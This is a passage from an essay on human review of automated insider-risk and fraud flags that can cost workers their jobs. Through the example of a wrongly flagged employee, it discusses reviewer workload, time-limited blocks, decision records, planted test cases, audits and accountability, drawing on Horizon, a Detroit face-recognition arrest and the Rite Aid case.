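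The firm could also send Peter fewer false flags. If a better tool still caught nine thieves but flagged only ten innocent people, and Peter cleared half of those, 64% of the people sanctioned would be guilty. That is a higher share than a far more careful review would achieve with the old tool. The face-matching study suggests that the ten innocent people would be harder to clear, because the tool would already have removed the easy cases. But even if Peter cleared only two, 53% of the people sanctioned would be guilty.

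Peter will quickly clear someone whose manager asked for the files by email, because he can find the request. Even in a good review, he is most likely to fail innocent people whose explanation left no trace, or whose only witness has since left the firm. Ines would be one of them if her manager had forgotten the call.

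## How can the work be organised so that a named person decides and explains?

In most of the experiments on reviewers, they had seconds or minutes for each case and no one to call. A firm can give Peter more time and someone to call, but only for a limited number of cases, so it has to separate the flags that could lead to someone losing their job from the day's other alarms.

### Three minutes or four hours

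Suppose the firm receives 1,000 alerts a day and has eight security analysts on duty, each with six working hours after meetings and breaks. That gives them 2,880 minutes, or just under three minutes per alert, which is too little time to investigate a person. Nearly all the alerts concern machines, though, and the insider-risk tool flags only about 109 people a year. Spending four hours on each person would take about 440 hours, or a third of one analyst's working year. Taking those hours from the general queue would reduce the time for each ordinary alert by about four seconds.

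The four hours are an assumption. They allow Peter half an hour to read the logs, half an hour to talk to Ines, two hours to check what she tells him and an hour to write it up. A case of invoice fraud with a dozen suppliers would take far longer.

A platform with 200 fraud flags a night can't copy this. At four hours per flag, it would need 800 hours of work a day, or 133 analysts. Even at half an hour per flag, it would need 17. It could hire them, raise its threshold so that the software flags fewer people, or respond to most flags with something milder than a block, such as holding back one disputed fare. If it does none of these, it will block people whose cases nobody has investigated.

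The specialists who checked AI-graded tests for Faas and colleagues disliked reviewing every answer. They preferred to learn the system's weaknesses and look for errors there. That approach is sensible for server alerts but would be unfair for decisions about people, because someone could lose their job over a type of flag considered reliable without anyone having looked at their case.

### What the software may do by itself

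Baum and Laux describe a car whose driver must confirm each lane change, but whose emergency brake works automatically because nobody could react fast enough. People can still adjust beforehand how easily the brake triggers. Ines's firm could divide its measures the same way, so that the tool may block her access to the archive at 1:41 but only Peter may suspend her.

The block should cover only the archive and end automatically at a fixed time, such as noon, unless Peter extends it under his own name and writes down why. That way, Ines gets her access back if nobody reviews her case. The unresolved vetting alerts that MANTECH complained about had the opposite effect, keeping people out of new positions until somebody acted.

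Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, propose matching the kind of oversight to the risk. They give financial fraud detection as an example of a system that can run with a person on the loop, who monitors it and steps in occasionally without slowing it down. This works for a bank that holds a suspicious card payment for an hour, but not for a platform that closes a courier's account, even though the platform would also call its software fraud detection. Kandikatla and Radeljić want a person in the loop where a system's output may have a significant impact, so a firm should classify each measure separately, even when one tool triggers them all.

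The firm should also keep paying Ines while it investigates. Under the statutory code on disciplinary procedures from Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, employers should keep any paid suspension as brief as possible and under review. Paying suspended staff protects innocent people and gives the firm a reason to investigate quickly. If Peter suspended 20 people a year for three days each, the firm would pay for 60 days of work it didn't get, but if each investigation took three weeks, it would pay for 300 days.

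Some of that money will go to people who did steal. Self-employed drivers have no salary for a platform to keep paying, so it would have to pay them roughly their average recent earnings. A driver who had inflated those earnings by fraud would then profit from it twice. The platform could hold back the payment until it settles the case, but an innocent driver would still have to get through the week without it.

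The most likely failure is that the temporary block becomes permanent. Peter extends it by a day because he is busy, then by another, and after two weeks Ines has lost her project to a colleague. The firm could prevent this by treating any restriction that keeps someone from their normal work for more than a day as a livelihood decision, with all the steps such a decision requires.

### A decider who can refuse

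The firm should name Peter as the person who decides on suspensions after a flag, with a deputy for the days he is away. The personnel department should not be able to suspend anyone over a flag unless Peter or the deputy has signed the decision. The head of security may overrule Peter, but then becomes the decider, signs the letter and writes the reasons, so that Peter's name does not end up under a suspension he opposed.

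Ines's employer could put the Platform Work Directive's protection for overseers in Peter's contract. This would shield him from being openly penalised for overriding the tool, but not from a lukewarm appraisal. Naming him also makes him easy to blame for errors he could not have caught.

The person who decides also needs a standard to apply. The university tutors in a three-month study by Faas and colleagues, published in October 2026, had no clear guidance on how their chatbot should behave. One tutor noticed that they had judged something to be a problem in one chat but not in another. The tutors asked for a common standard, partly out of fairness. Faas and colleagues conclude that somebody, such as the teaching team or the provider, has to choose the standard and take responsibility for it. Otherwise, the choice is left to whoever is reviewing.

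At Ines's firm, the head of security might write a rule that Peter may suspend someone only if files have left the firm, or if the person took confidential files and can't give an explanation that Peter can check. Ines could then dispute the facts, which Peter must answer for, or the rule, which the head of security must answer for.

### Evidence before the score

Peter should read the file logs and write down a first judgement before he opens the score or the AI assistant's summary. The logs should come straight from the file server, because an extract chosen by the tool would already be filtered by what the tool rates as important. In experiments, deciding first reduced over-reliance on AI but didn't remove it.

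Reading the logs first also helps Peter keep the independent judgement that Baum and Laux value. In one of their examples, a surgeon relies on a digital overlay to see the structures beneath tissue and bone. If Peter starts with the assistant's summary, he similarly relies on the assistant for his view of the logs. This argument is about what independent judgement requires, and it doesn't prove that reading the logs first will make him more accurate.

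Peter would still know that the tool had flagged Ines. The firm could mix in downloads that the tool didn't flag, so that he couldn't assume every case he received had been flagged. If it added one for every flag, reading the extra logs would take him about 55 hours a year. But he would then be examining workers nobody suspected, and their representatives would have good reason to object. It would be better to mix in closed cases with the names and dates changed, which the firm could also use to test him.

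### Reasons for agreeing with the flag

In the "approve" button version of his job, Peter had to fill in a form to reject a proposal but not to approve one. The British Home Office seems to have built the same difference into Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool that recommends what immigration officials should do next in a case. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The campaign group obtained internal documents after a year of freedom of information requests and a complaint to the data protection regulator. The training materials mention recommendations on deportations and the conditions of immigration bail.

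Privacy International campaigns against such systems, and its account depends on its own reading of the documents. Evidence from an organisation with clients in immigration detention supports part of that account. The organisation found that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving any reasons, and Privacy International quoted it in August 2025 when announcing a formal complaint to the regulator. The Home Office says in the document from the ICO that staff consider each recommendation. Both statements can be true, because an official can consider a recommendation, agree with it and write nothing.

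The difference in paperwork is therefore fairly well supported, but its effect is unknown. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, October 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, still lists IPIC among the tools that the Home Office is trialling or using, and describes it as opaque. The Home Office describes IPIC as a set of business rules that include or exclude cases under certain conditions, so it may be simpler than "AI" suggests, but the form would have the same effect on a tired official.

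If officials have to explain only their rejections, designers can't learn from the recommendations that officials wrongly accept, and those are the errors that hurt the person concerned. There is still a reasonable case for asking only about rejections, because they show designers where a rule goes wrong, while agreements seem to teach them nothing. But the explanations also take time. An analyst who has under three minutes for each alert and must use two of them to fill in a rejection form has less than a minute left to think.

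Peter should give a reason whichever way he decides, and the reason should contain at least one fact that the tool didn't supply. "I found no written request, and she could not tell me who had asked for the copy" would be enough to suspend Ines, but "High score, large download" would not be. He should also have at least as long to reverse a suspension as he has to reverse a clearance.

After fifty cases, Peter may start pasting in the same sentence. Someone can search a year's records for identical wording, but that misses sentences that have been slightly reworded. The rule would also be unworkable for 1,000 alerts a day, because writing the reasons would take up the time needed for the checks.

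### Hearing and appeal

In the second letter to Ines, Peter suspended her and then asked for her side. He should have asked first. He could then have checked the phone records that morning and might never have suspended her. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber, it accepted only one decision as plausibly human, and that decision was about a driver who had attended an interview beforehand.

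American public employees have had a similar protection since *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985). A school board dismissed James Loudermill, a security guard, for dishonesty after it found that he had a felony conviction from 1968. He had written on his job application that he had none. Loudermill said he had thought the conviction was for a misdemeanour, but the board had not asked him about it before dismissing him. The Supreme Court held that before a public employer dismisses someone who has a legal right to keep their job, it must explain the charge and the evidence and give them a chance to respond. This hearing can be short if a fuller one follows the dismissal. Most private employees in the United States have no such right.

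By the time Peter rings Ines, the tool has blocked the archive and he has saved the logs. If she is a thief, the call might warn her, and she could still hide a copy at home. If someone, such as an engineer with control of a power station, might do serious damage within the hour, the firm can suspend them on full pay and hear their side the same day. The Supreme Court suggested paid suspension for employees whose presence would be a significant hazard.

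A hearing is useless if Peter has already made up his mind. The firm can partly test for this by having him record what the person said and what he checked as a result. If none of 60 hearings led him to check anything, he is probably holding them for show.

Appeals go to Maria in the legal department, who had no part in the decision. The Acas code recommends that, wherever possible, appeals be heard by a manager who was not previously involved. Maria should read Ines's statement and the logs before she reads Peter's reasons, just as Peter read the logs before the score. She may still be reluctant to embarrass a colleague she has lunch with. A company of twelve people may have nobody who was uninvolved, and would then have to pay someone from outside to hear the appeal.

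### Ines's decision record

If Peter follows these steps on the morning of 3 March, his decision record might look like this:

| Entry | What Peter wrote |
|---|---|
| Flag | The tool flagged Ines at 1:41. Score 80, threshold 45, software version 6.2. It used file logs, login times and personnel records. It has no phone records. |
| Automatic measure | The tool blocked her access to the project archive at 1:41. The block ends at 12:00 today. Her pay, email and other files are unaffected. |
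| Evidence I read first | The server log shows about 4,000 files from a project she works on. She saved them to her work computer. I found no transfer out of the firm and no written request. The server team moves this archive tomorrow. |
| First judgement, 9:35 | Possibly a backup before the move. I need to know who asked for it. |
| Score and AI summary, opened 9:40 | The summary calls the download "consistent with data theft" and leaves out the move. My judgement hasn't changed. |
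| What Ines told me, 10:00 | Her manager rang yesterday evening and asked her to save a copy. She ran it at night because the server is slow during the day. |
| What I checked | The phone records show a six-minute call from her manager at 18:32. The copy is still on her work computer. The manager is on leave and didn't answer. |
| Decision, 11:10 | No suspension. I restored her access at 11:15. |
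| Reasons | The call and the move fit her account, and no files have left the firm. |
| What speaks against it | The phone records don't show what they talked about. I will ask the manager on 9 March. |
| Who can review this | Maria, legal department. |
| Result, 9 March | The manager confirmed the request. I counted the flag as false and asked the server team to warn us before the next move. |

The recorded times make it harder to write the first judgement afterwards. The system should set them itself and lock each entry before it opens the next. The entry on the reasons against the decision gives Maria, or a court, a starting point. The firm can use the version number to run the alert again if Ines asks what would have prevented it. Some details, such as the exact inputs on the night, may exist only in the provider's logs.

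A record like this also describes an innocent woman's phone calls and working habits, so the firm should restrict who can read it and delete it once the time for a complaint has passed. The firm should not feed the record back into the tool as a sign that security has looked at Ines before.

### Better screens for dull work

Peter may open Ines's case after a morning of routine alerts. The tutors in the study by Faas and colleagues found their checking "boring" and "tiring". The students had 2,493 exchanges with the chatbot in one semester, far too many for anyone to follow as they happened.

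After two months, Faas and colleagues changed the software in six ways. Among other things, the tutors could now filter the conversations, share interesting ones with each other, receive comments on their own feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also revised the chatbot's instructions in line with the tutors' earlier comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. In questionnaires, all but one felt more competent at the task than before, and the other reported no change. But they still found the work repetitive. They used the new screens for only about three weeks, and the study measured how the work felt, so it can't show whether they caught more of the chatbot's errors.

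Some of this would transfer to Peter's team. He should hear the outcomes of his decisions, such as the manager's confirmation on 9 March, because otherwise he can't learn from them. The team also needs an approved place to discuss difficult cases. The tutors had been sharing anonymised chats through private channels before the researchers gave them a page for it. If security analysts did the same with personnel files, they would be leaking data.

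The popular filter is a worse model for Peter's queue. Tutors used it to pick the most stimulating conversations, which does little harm in a statistics course, but if Peter chose his cases by interest, one about a plain file download might wait for days. His queue should put the people who have lost the most access, or waited longest, at the top.

### Planted cases

The firm can test whether Peter catches errors by giving him cases to which it already knows the answer. Airports routinely do this with luggage screeners, who get out of practice because bombs and guns are so rare. In the experiments summarised in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people found a smaller share of the targets when these appeared in 2% of images than when they appeared in 50%, and they were quicker to decide that nothing was there.

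Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. Screeners see a message when they find one, and the system records how many they miss. Under EU rules, many airports suspend screeners from screening if they fall below a minimum, until they have had more training and passed a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of the planted threats.

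However, screeners can sometimes tell that they are looking at a test. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 of the airport's screeners rate 600 planted images. By their ratings, 34% had a visible fault or showed an implausible situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images that placed the weapon among loose items in a tray and 8% for those that placed it in a bag or suitcase. The 88% may therefore overstate how well the screeners would do with a real bomb.

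Planting also changes what people look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the 250 real displays contained a T. Half the students also got 50 planted displays with a T, scattered among the real ones, and the other half got 50 practice displays in one block. Both groups found more of the real Ts than they did without the extra displays, and false alarms stayed rare.

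A later experiment had two possible targets, T and O, and the students improved mostly on the letter that the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they looked at shapes resembling that letter rather than inspecting more of the display. If Ines's firm planted only large downloads at night, Peter might get better at spotting those but no better at spotting invoice fraud.

The bigger danger for Ines is that planted thieves would make theft seem more common than it is. Making targets seem more common appeared to be how planting helped the students in Becker and colleagues' study. That suits an airport, where a false alarm usually means searching a bag, but Peter's false alarms are suspensions. In the studies of rare targets, people who saw more targets also raised more false alarms. Becker and colleagues found no such increase, but their students were looking for a T, which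 is either there or not, while a download at night is open to interpretation. The firm should therefore plant innocent people and thieves in roughly their real proportions. At 8%, a set of 20 would include about 18 innocent people and two thieves.

A platform whose software was right 98% of the time would face the reverse of the airport's problem, because the rare case would be the innocent person. Planting innocent cases among those under review might keep reviewers alert to real ones. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it follows from the same mechanism.

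Planting a case for Peter takes more than a stored image because he rings managers and talks to the people concerned. Colleagues would have to play these roles, and he might notice that the invented worker isn't in the staff directory. In a simpler version, the firm would stop the exercise after he has read the logs and ask him what is missing and whom he would ring. In either version, the firm must make sure that no planted case can lead to action against a real worker.

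Twenty full cases take about 80 hours a year, and the results will be rough. If Peter clears 16 of the 18 innocent people, or 89%, his true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 99%. Of the 100 innocent people the tool flags each year, he could therefore wrongly suspend as few as one or as many as 35. A year of planted cases can reveal a reviewer who approves everything, but it can't show which of two competent reviewers is better.

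### Second reviews and successful appeals

In a blind second review, another analyst works through one of Peter's cases without seeing the score or his decision, and the firm compares the two results. The cases sampled have to include people Peter cleared. Repeating the whole investigation for one case in five would take another 88 hours a year. The 109 flags, the planted cases and the second reviews would together take about 600 hours, less than half of one analyst's working year.

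A high agreement rate between the two analysts can be misleading. If each cleared 90% of people at random, without reading anything, they would still agree in 82% of cases, since both would clear 81% and both would suspend 1%. An agreement rate of 85% would therefore be almost no evidence that they had reviewed the cases carefully. Two analysts with the same training may also overlook the same thing. Becker and colleagues note that evidence on having two people search for rare targets is mixed: one study found fewer misses and another found no improvement. They add that using two people may be too expensive in practice.

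Appeals test Peter's decisions on real cases, where the person appealing is motivated to find his mistakes. Maria should record why she reverses a decision, because a reversal based on evidence Peter already had probably means he made a mistake, while one based on a new document from Ines may not. A low number of successful appeals is hard to interpret, because people who are ashamed, can't afford advice or have already found another job don't appeal. The firm can learn more by also having Maria review a few suspensions that nobody contested.

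### What an auditor can check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could check whether a firm meets the AI Act's rules on oversight. One is a checklist, which would ask whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This takes little effort, but a firm can tick every box and still have overseers who catch nothing. It is also hard to know where the list should end, since it could also cover the overseer's skills, the length of a shift and much else.

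In an empirical test, overseers would work with the system for a set period while researchers measured whether the overseers noticed and corrected wrong outputs. This comes much closer to what the law is for. But it needs people who know how to run such studies, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after a software update or a change of staff.

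Some requirements have no right answer to test against. Langer and colleagues point out that fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. Without clear standards, small businesses can't tell whether they are complying, and almost any firm can argue afterwards that its arrangement was the best possible.

They suggest combining the two, for instance by testing empirically when a checklist gives no clear result. But the "approve" button version of Peter's job would clearly pass the checklist, so nobody would go on to test him. It would be better to decide whom to test by the harm a reviewer can do, and to test anyone whose decisions can put people out of work.

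An auditor could start such a test by drawing ten decision records at random, comparing their times with the system's logs, and asking the ten people affected whether anyone had spoken to them before deciding. That would take a day or two, so even a small firm could do it.

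## Who answers when the reviewer could not have caught the error?

An auditor might find nothing wrong with Peter's work even though Ines lost her job because of an error he couldn't see. Suppose Ines sent the 4,000 files to the firm's own new server, which an update to the log software had wrongly labelled as external. The firm's file log therefore shows that she sent them to an outside address. Ines denies sending anything out. Peter checks the log again and finds the same entry, and the firm dismisses her in a letter with his name on it. Two months later the software's provider discovers its mistake. Peter had heard her side and looked for independent evidence, but that evidence was wrong too.

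### Blaming the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people often assign blame in such cases. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators had to infer it from a tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that started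 the accident, and had kept the reactor running.

Rules can also shift blame towards the operator. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, while an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot handed over control as designed. The pilots lost control and 228 people died. If the autopilot worked correctly by definition, only the pilots can be at fault. A security company could similarly argue that its tool correctly reported a large download and that a human made the decision.

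Elish studied how the press and the public assign blame, not how courts do, and a few well-known accidents can't show how often operators get too much of it. The pilots had also made a real mistake by raising the plane's nose when they should have lowered it. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer rather than the operators. By then, investigators had spent months on the case and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Who gets the blame therefore depends partly on what people know when the story breaks. In Ines's case, people would first learn that Peter signed the letter.

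### When nobody seems to qualify

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) describes the opposite problem, in which nobody deserves the blame. If a machine works as its manual describes, we usually hold its operator responsible, because the manual lets the operator predict what it will do. If the machine is faulty, we hold the manufacturer responsible. Both rules assume that responsibility requires control.

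A machine that keeps learning can change the rules it follows after it leaves the factory. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that adapts to a building's traffic leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it. A *responsibility gap* arises in cases like this, when no one has enough control over the machine to be justly held responsible.

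Matthias rejects the idea that a human checker could fill the responsibility gap, in a footnote about software that detects cancer where no specialist is available. If every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. This argument only half applies to security work. Ines's firm has analysts, but it bought the tool because they can't look at everything. It may therefore appoint a reviewer who is responsible on paper but lacks the control that would justify that responsibility. The reviewer would then fill the gap as a moral crumple zone. The technology scholar Ben Green has criticised policies on human oversight partly for this reason.

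Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, reply that a system's apparent decisions result from goals, permissions and uses that people chose. They object to excusing a failure by calling the system "autonomous". Engineers use the word for software that runs without a prompt at each step. Kantian philosophers use it for a being that can choose its own moral principles, and only such a being could take the blame.

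At Ines's firm, the head of security chose the tool and the threshold, and somebody decided that Peter should handle 200 alarms in a shift. They could have predicted that the tool would flag about 100 innocent people a year and that Peter would be too rushed to check each flag properly, though not that the tool would flag Ines on 3 March. Similarly, an airline that sells 110 tickets for 100 seats is responsible for leaving passengers behind, even if it doesn't know which ones. Matthias's argument is about unpredictable individual outcomes and doesn't excuse people who knowingly accept an error rate.

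In *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences*, Rana (2026) proposes a similar standard for technology companies. A company's responsibility to respect human rights should grow with its control over design, data and business relationships, and with its ability to foresee or limit harm. It should also grow if the company alone holds the evidence people need to challenge a decision. Rana doesn't claim that every harm should lead to legal liability.

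Asking who made these choices doesn't always identify someone to blame. In the case of the mislabelled server, the head of security may have bought a reputable product and given Peter plenty of time, and the provider may have tested its update carefully. But accountability in Bovens's sense is a duty to explain oneself and face consequences, and the firm has that duty whether or not anyone deserves blame. Matthias notes that society sometimes shares the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. Here the firm should bear the cost, because it benefits from the software and can insure itself against mistakes. It should therefore give Ines her job back and pay her lost wages.

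### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The British Post Office's Horizon system put thousands of people in much the same position, though it was accounting software rather than AI. Fujitsu supplied it, and the Post Office introduced it in its branches from 1999. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most of these branches, and the Post Office demanded that they make up any shortfall in their accounts.

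Seema Misra ran a branch in West Byfleet, Surrey. In 2008 the Post Office suspended her over a shortfall of about £74,000 and later prosecuted her for theft. Her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault and repeatedly asked for more of its data, but judges refused to stop the trial. A jury convicted her in 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal overturned her conviction in April 2021.

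Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors, mostly the Post Office, brought more than 900 cases based on data from the Horizon software. In 2019 the High Court found that errors in the software could create false shortfalls. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in May 2024. Taxpayers have funded most of the compensation, which exceeds £1 billion.

Until 2000, anyone who wanted to use computer evidence in an English criminal court had to show that the computer was working properly. Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules* describes the repeal of this requirement, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. Courts then relied on a common-law presumption that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. A defendant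 can rebut the presumption, but the evidence to do so is hard to get without access to the system, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, and the sub-postmasters didn't have the access that the Post Office and Fujitsu had.

The presumption was not the only cause. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the government's view that the miscarriages of justice resulted from deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, which a different presumption could not have prevented. This view has some support, since the jury in Misra's trial did hear arguments about Horizon's reliability, and many other sub-postmasters lost their branches without a trial or pleaded guilty. But the presumption made it easier to leave the evidence unexamined, because an organisation that doesn't have to prove its software works may prefer not to look at the error records.

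Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice stopped collecting evidence on the question in April 2025. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed abolishing the presumption, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Her proposal would have required courts to be reasonably satisfied that computer evidence was reliable, unless nobody challenged it or could reasonably challenge it. Another peer, Lord Arbuthnot, believed after meeting the minister that she preferred to change the rules of court. He also relayed her department's comparison with other countries, including Germany, where systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output. Chakrabarti withdrew the proposal after the minister promised further work.

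On 1 May 2026, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal courts' rules, approved draft changes on computer evidence, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* mention "potentially severe consequences" if someone had to prove that the computer worked in every case. That worry is reasonable, since many prosecutions include text messages or bank records that nobody disputes, but Chakrabarti's proposal largely avoided the problem by letting courts accept unchallenged evidence. The committee's next set of rules, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, mostly took effect on 5 October. It did not amend the part on hearsay, where the changes would belong, and the presumption itself also remained.

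New criminal rules wouldn't help Ines anyway, because she would challenge her dismissal in an employment tribunal. Arbuthnot asked the minister to change the civil rules as well. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a computer error without access to the system, a question that also applies to employment tribunals. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office was already opposing the first appeal over Capture, the faulty software that some branches used before Horizon.

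### A face match in Detroit

In October 2018, a man stole watches worth about $3,800 from a Shinola shop in Detroit. The following March, an examiner for the Michigan State Police used a blurry still from the shop's camera to search a database of faces. The software returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams as a possible match. The resulting report carried a warning in capital letters that it was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

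A Detroit detective put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. She had not witnessed the theft and had only watched the same footage, but she picked Williams. The detective sought a warrant without speaking to Williams or finding out where he had been on the day of the theft. On 9 January 2020, police arrested Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning, he held the shop's picture next to his face, and the detectives could see that he was a different man. Prosecutors dropped the case.

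The line-up repeated the software's comparison, so it wasn't the independent check it seemed to be. The software had picked Williams because he looked like the man in the footage, so someone who knew the thief only from that footage was likely to pick him too. Although an arrest isn't a livelihood decision, Williams missed work because of his, and the line-up had the same weakness as Uber's rule that two employees had to agree.

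Detroit's police chief, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work. That was partly fair, because the detective could have caught the error by asking Williams where he had been. This case therefore differs from Peter's, and the detective wasn't simply a moral crumple zone. But Craig also said publicly that if the police used only the software, they would fail to solve 95 to 97% of cases. If the department's leaders knew how unreliable a match was, they should have required further evidence before an arrest.

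Williams sued the city, the chief and the detective, but not the company that supplied the software. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face-recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. The department must also train officers and review earlier cases in which it used the technology to obtain a warrant. The new rules cover decisions that only the department's leaders could make, so an apology from the detective would not have changed them.

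### Rite Aid as the responsible deployer

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020. The software compared customers with a database of people the company suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct, and many of the pictures were poor. When it found a match, employees received an alert on their phones and might follow the customer, search them, order them to leave or call the police.

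On 19 December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused the company of using the technology unfairly. According to its complaint, the software produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, the software sent more than 900 alerts about one picture to over 130 shops from New York to Seattle. In one case, employees stopped and searched an eleven-year-old girl.

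The employees had little chance of recognising a false match. According to the FTC, Rite Aid generally didn't show them the software's confidence score and trained them poorly. The agency therefore concentrated on the company's own choices. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it, set adequate standards for pictures, or tracked how often matches were wrong. One supplier expressly refused in its contract to guarantee accuracy. An operator can't change such a contract, but a company can test the product itself or refuse to sign.

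Rite Aid agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years and to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed from them. It disputed the accusations and said it had only tried the technology in a limited number of shops. Because the company settled, no court decided who was right. The settlement included no fine and no compensation for the people employees had wrongly accused, and it didn't cover the suppliers. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, before the ban ended.

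The Rite Aid case is the clearest of the three on who should answer, because the FTC held the deployer accountable for its own decisions. It also shows that a company can face consequences without the injured people receiving anything. Rite Aid's alerts concerned customers, but the same failures would be at least as serious if a shop used face recognition to accuse its cashiers.

### Records that suppliers hold

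A deployer may accept that it has to explain a decision but be unable to. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an analysis published by the privacy association IAPP in November 2026, Piernot and Jankov attribute this to the number of companies involved. One may supply the software, another the language model inside it and a third the servers, so the company that has to explain the decision often doesn't hold the evidence.

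Companies often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but according to Piernot and Jankov, they often don't record the model version, instructions, retrieved documents, settings and thresholds that shaped a particular result. If a supplier has updated or replaced the language model behind Peter's AI assistant by the time Ines appeals, the firm can show the panel the assistant's summary but may not be able to find out what produced it.

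The Post Office's contract with Fujitsu included only a limited number of requests each year for Horizon's detailed transaction records, and the Post Office had to pay for more. A contract like that discourages an organisation from looking for evidence that might clear someone.

The EU's AI Act will help a little once its postponed rules for Annex III systems apply in December 2027. High-risk systems must log events automatically. For remote face recognition, the logs must show at least when someone used the system, which database it searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The Act also requires providers and their component suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs.

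These rules leave large gaps. Each company must keep only the logs it controls, so a deployer doesn't have to obtain those on a supplier's servers. Six months is also short compared with how long some disputes last. The customer whom a phone company refused a €10 contract was still seeking an explanation six years after winning in court. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, but the EU has withdrawn it, as Medsker and Virmani note.

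A deployer can close some of the gaps by contract before it buys a tool. The provider should agree to:

- record the software version, settings and threshold behind every flag on a person, and let the deployer export them;
- announce updates that could change who gets flagged;
- keep the records until the time for a complaint has passed, and for longer if someone has complained;
- answer questions from an appeal panel or court at no extra charge.

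A small firm may not be able to get such terms from a large software company, and Ines usually can't enforce a contract between two businesses. Even full records may not let anyone reproduce a language model's sentence exactly. But the firm can save its own copy of the alert and that day's settings, and it can decide what happens when a record is missing. If it can't find out how a piece of evidence was produced, it shouldn't use that evidence against the worker. This rule would reverse the presumption that harmed the sub-postmasters. The firm might lose a few genuine cases, but it could still discipline a thief on other evidence, such as an email offering the files to a competitor.

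### Who has to explain what

Each person or organisation should explain the choices they controlled. In the table, the manager is the head of security, who sets the rules for Peter's work.

| | What they control | What they must be able to explain | What they need to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | The investigation and the decision in one case | What they checked, what the person said, and why they decided as they did | The decision record |
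| Manager | The threshold, the workload and the rules for suspending people | Why this many false flags is acceptable, and how a reviewer can investigate in the time allowed | The outcomes of past flags, caseloads and tests of reviewers |
| Deployer | The choice of tool, its use, and appeals | Why it uses the tool on its workers, what part the tool played, and how it will correct a mistake | Its own tests, the contract, and copies of alerts and settings |
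| Provider | The design, the training data and the updates | What the tool measures, how often and for whom it is wrong, and what each update changed | Test results, a history of changes, and the logs it holds |

Whichever row her problem belongs to, Ines should be able to complain to her employer, which would have to get answers from the other parties. Her employer would also pay her first and then try to recover the money from the provider, because she has no contract with the provider and can't wait for the two companies to settle their dispute.

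In the case of the mislabelled server, Peter can show that he asked Ines for her side and checked the log twice. The head of security has to explain why a single log entry was enough for a dismissal, and might decide to require a second source. The provider has to explain the faulty update and identify every customer that received it. Ines's employer then has to search its decision records for other people it accused because of the same label, including any who never appealed.

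## Should a human have to explain every such decision?

Ines's employer can't tell in advance which of its decisions will be wrong, so it needs a rule about which ones a person must explain. The main proposals range from having a person explain every decision to involving a person only when someone appeals.

### A reason every time

Someone who loses work over a flag can dispute only the reasons they know. If a firm explained only the decisions it doubted, it would not explain the mistakes it was sure were correct. Having to explain every decision also makes the person deciding look for reasons to give the worker, and they may notice that they have no evidence.

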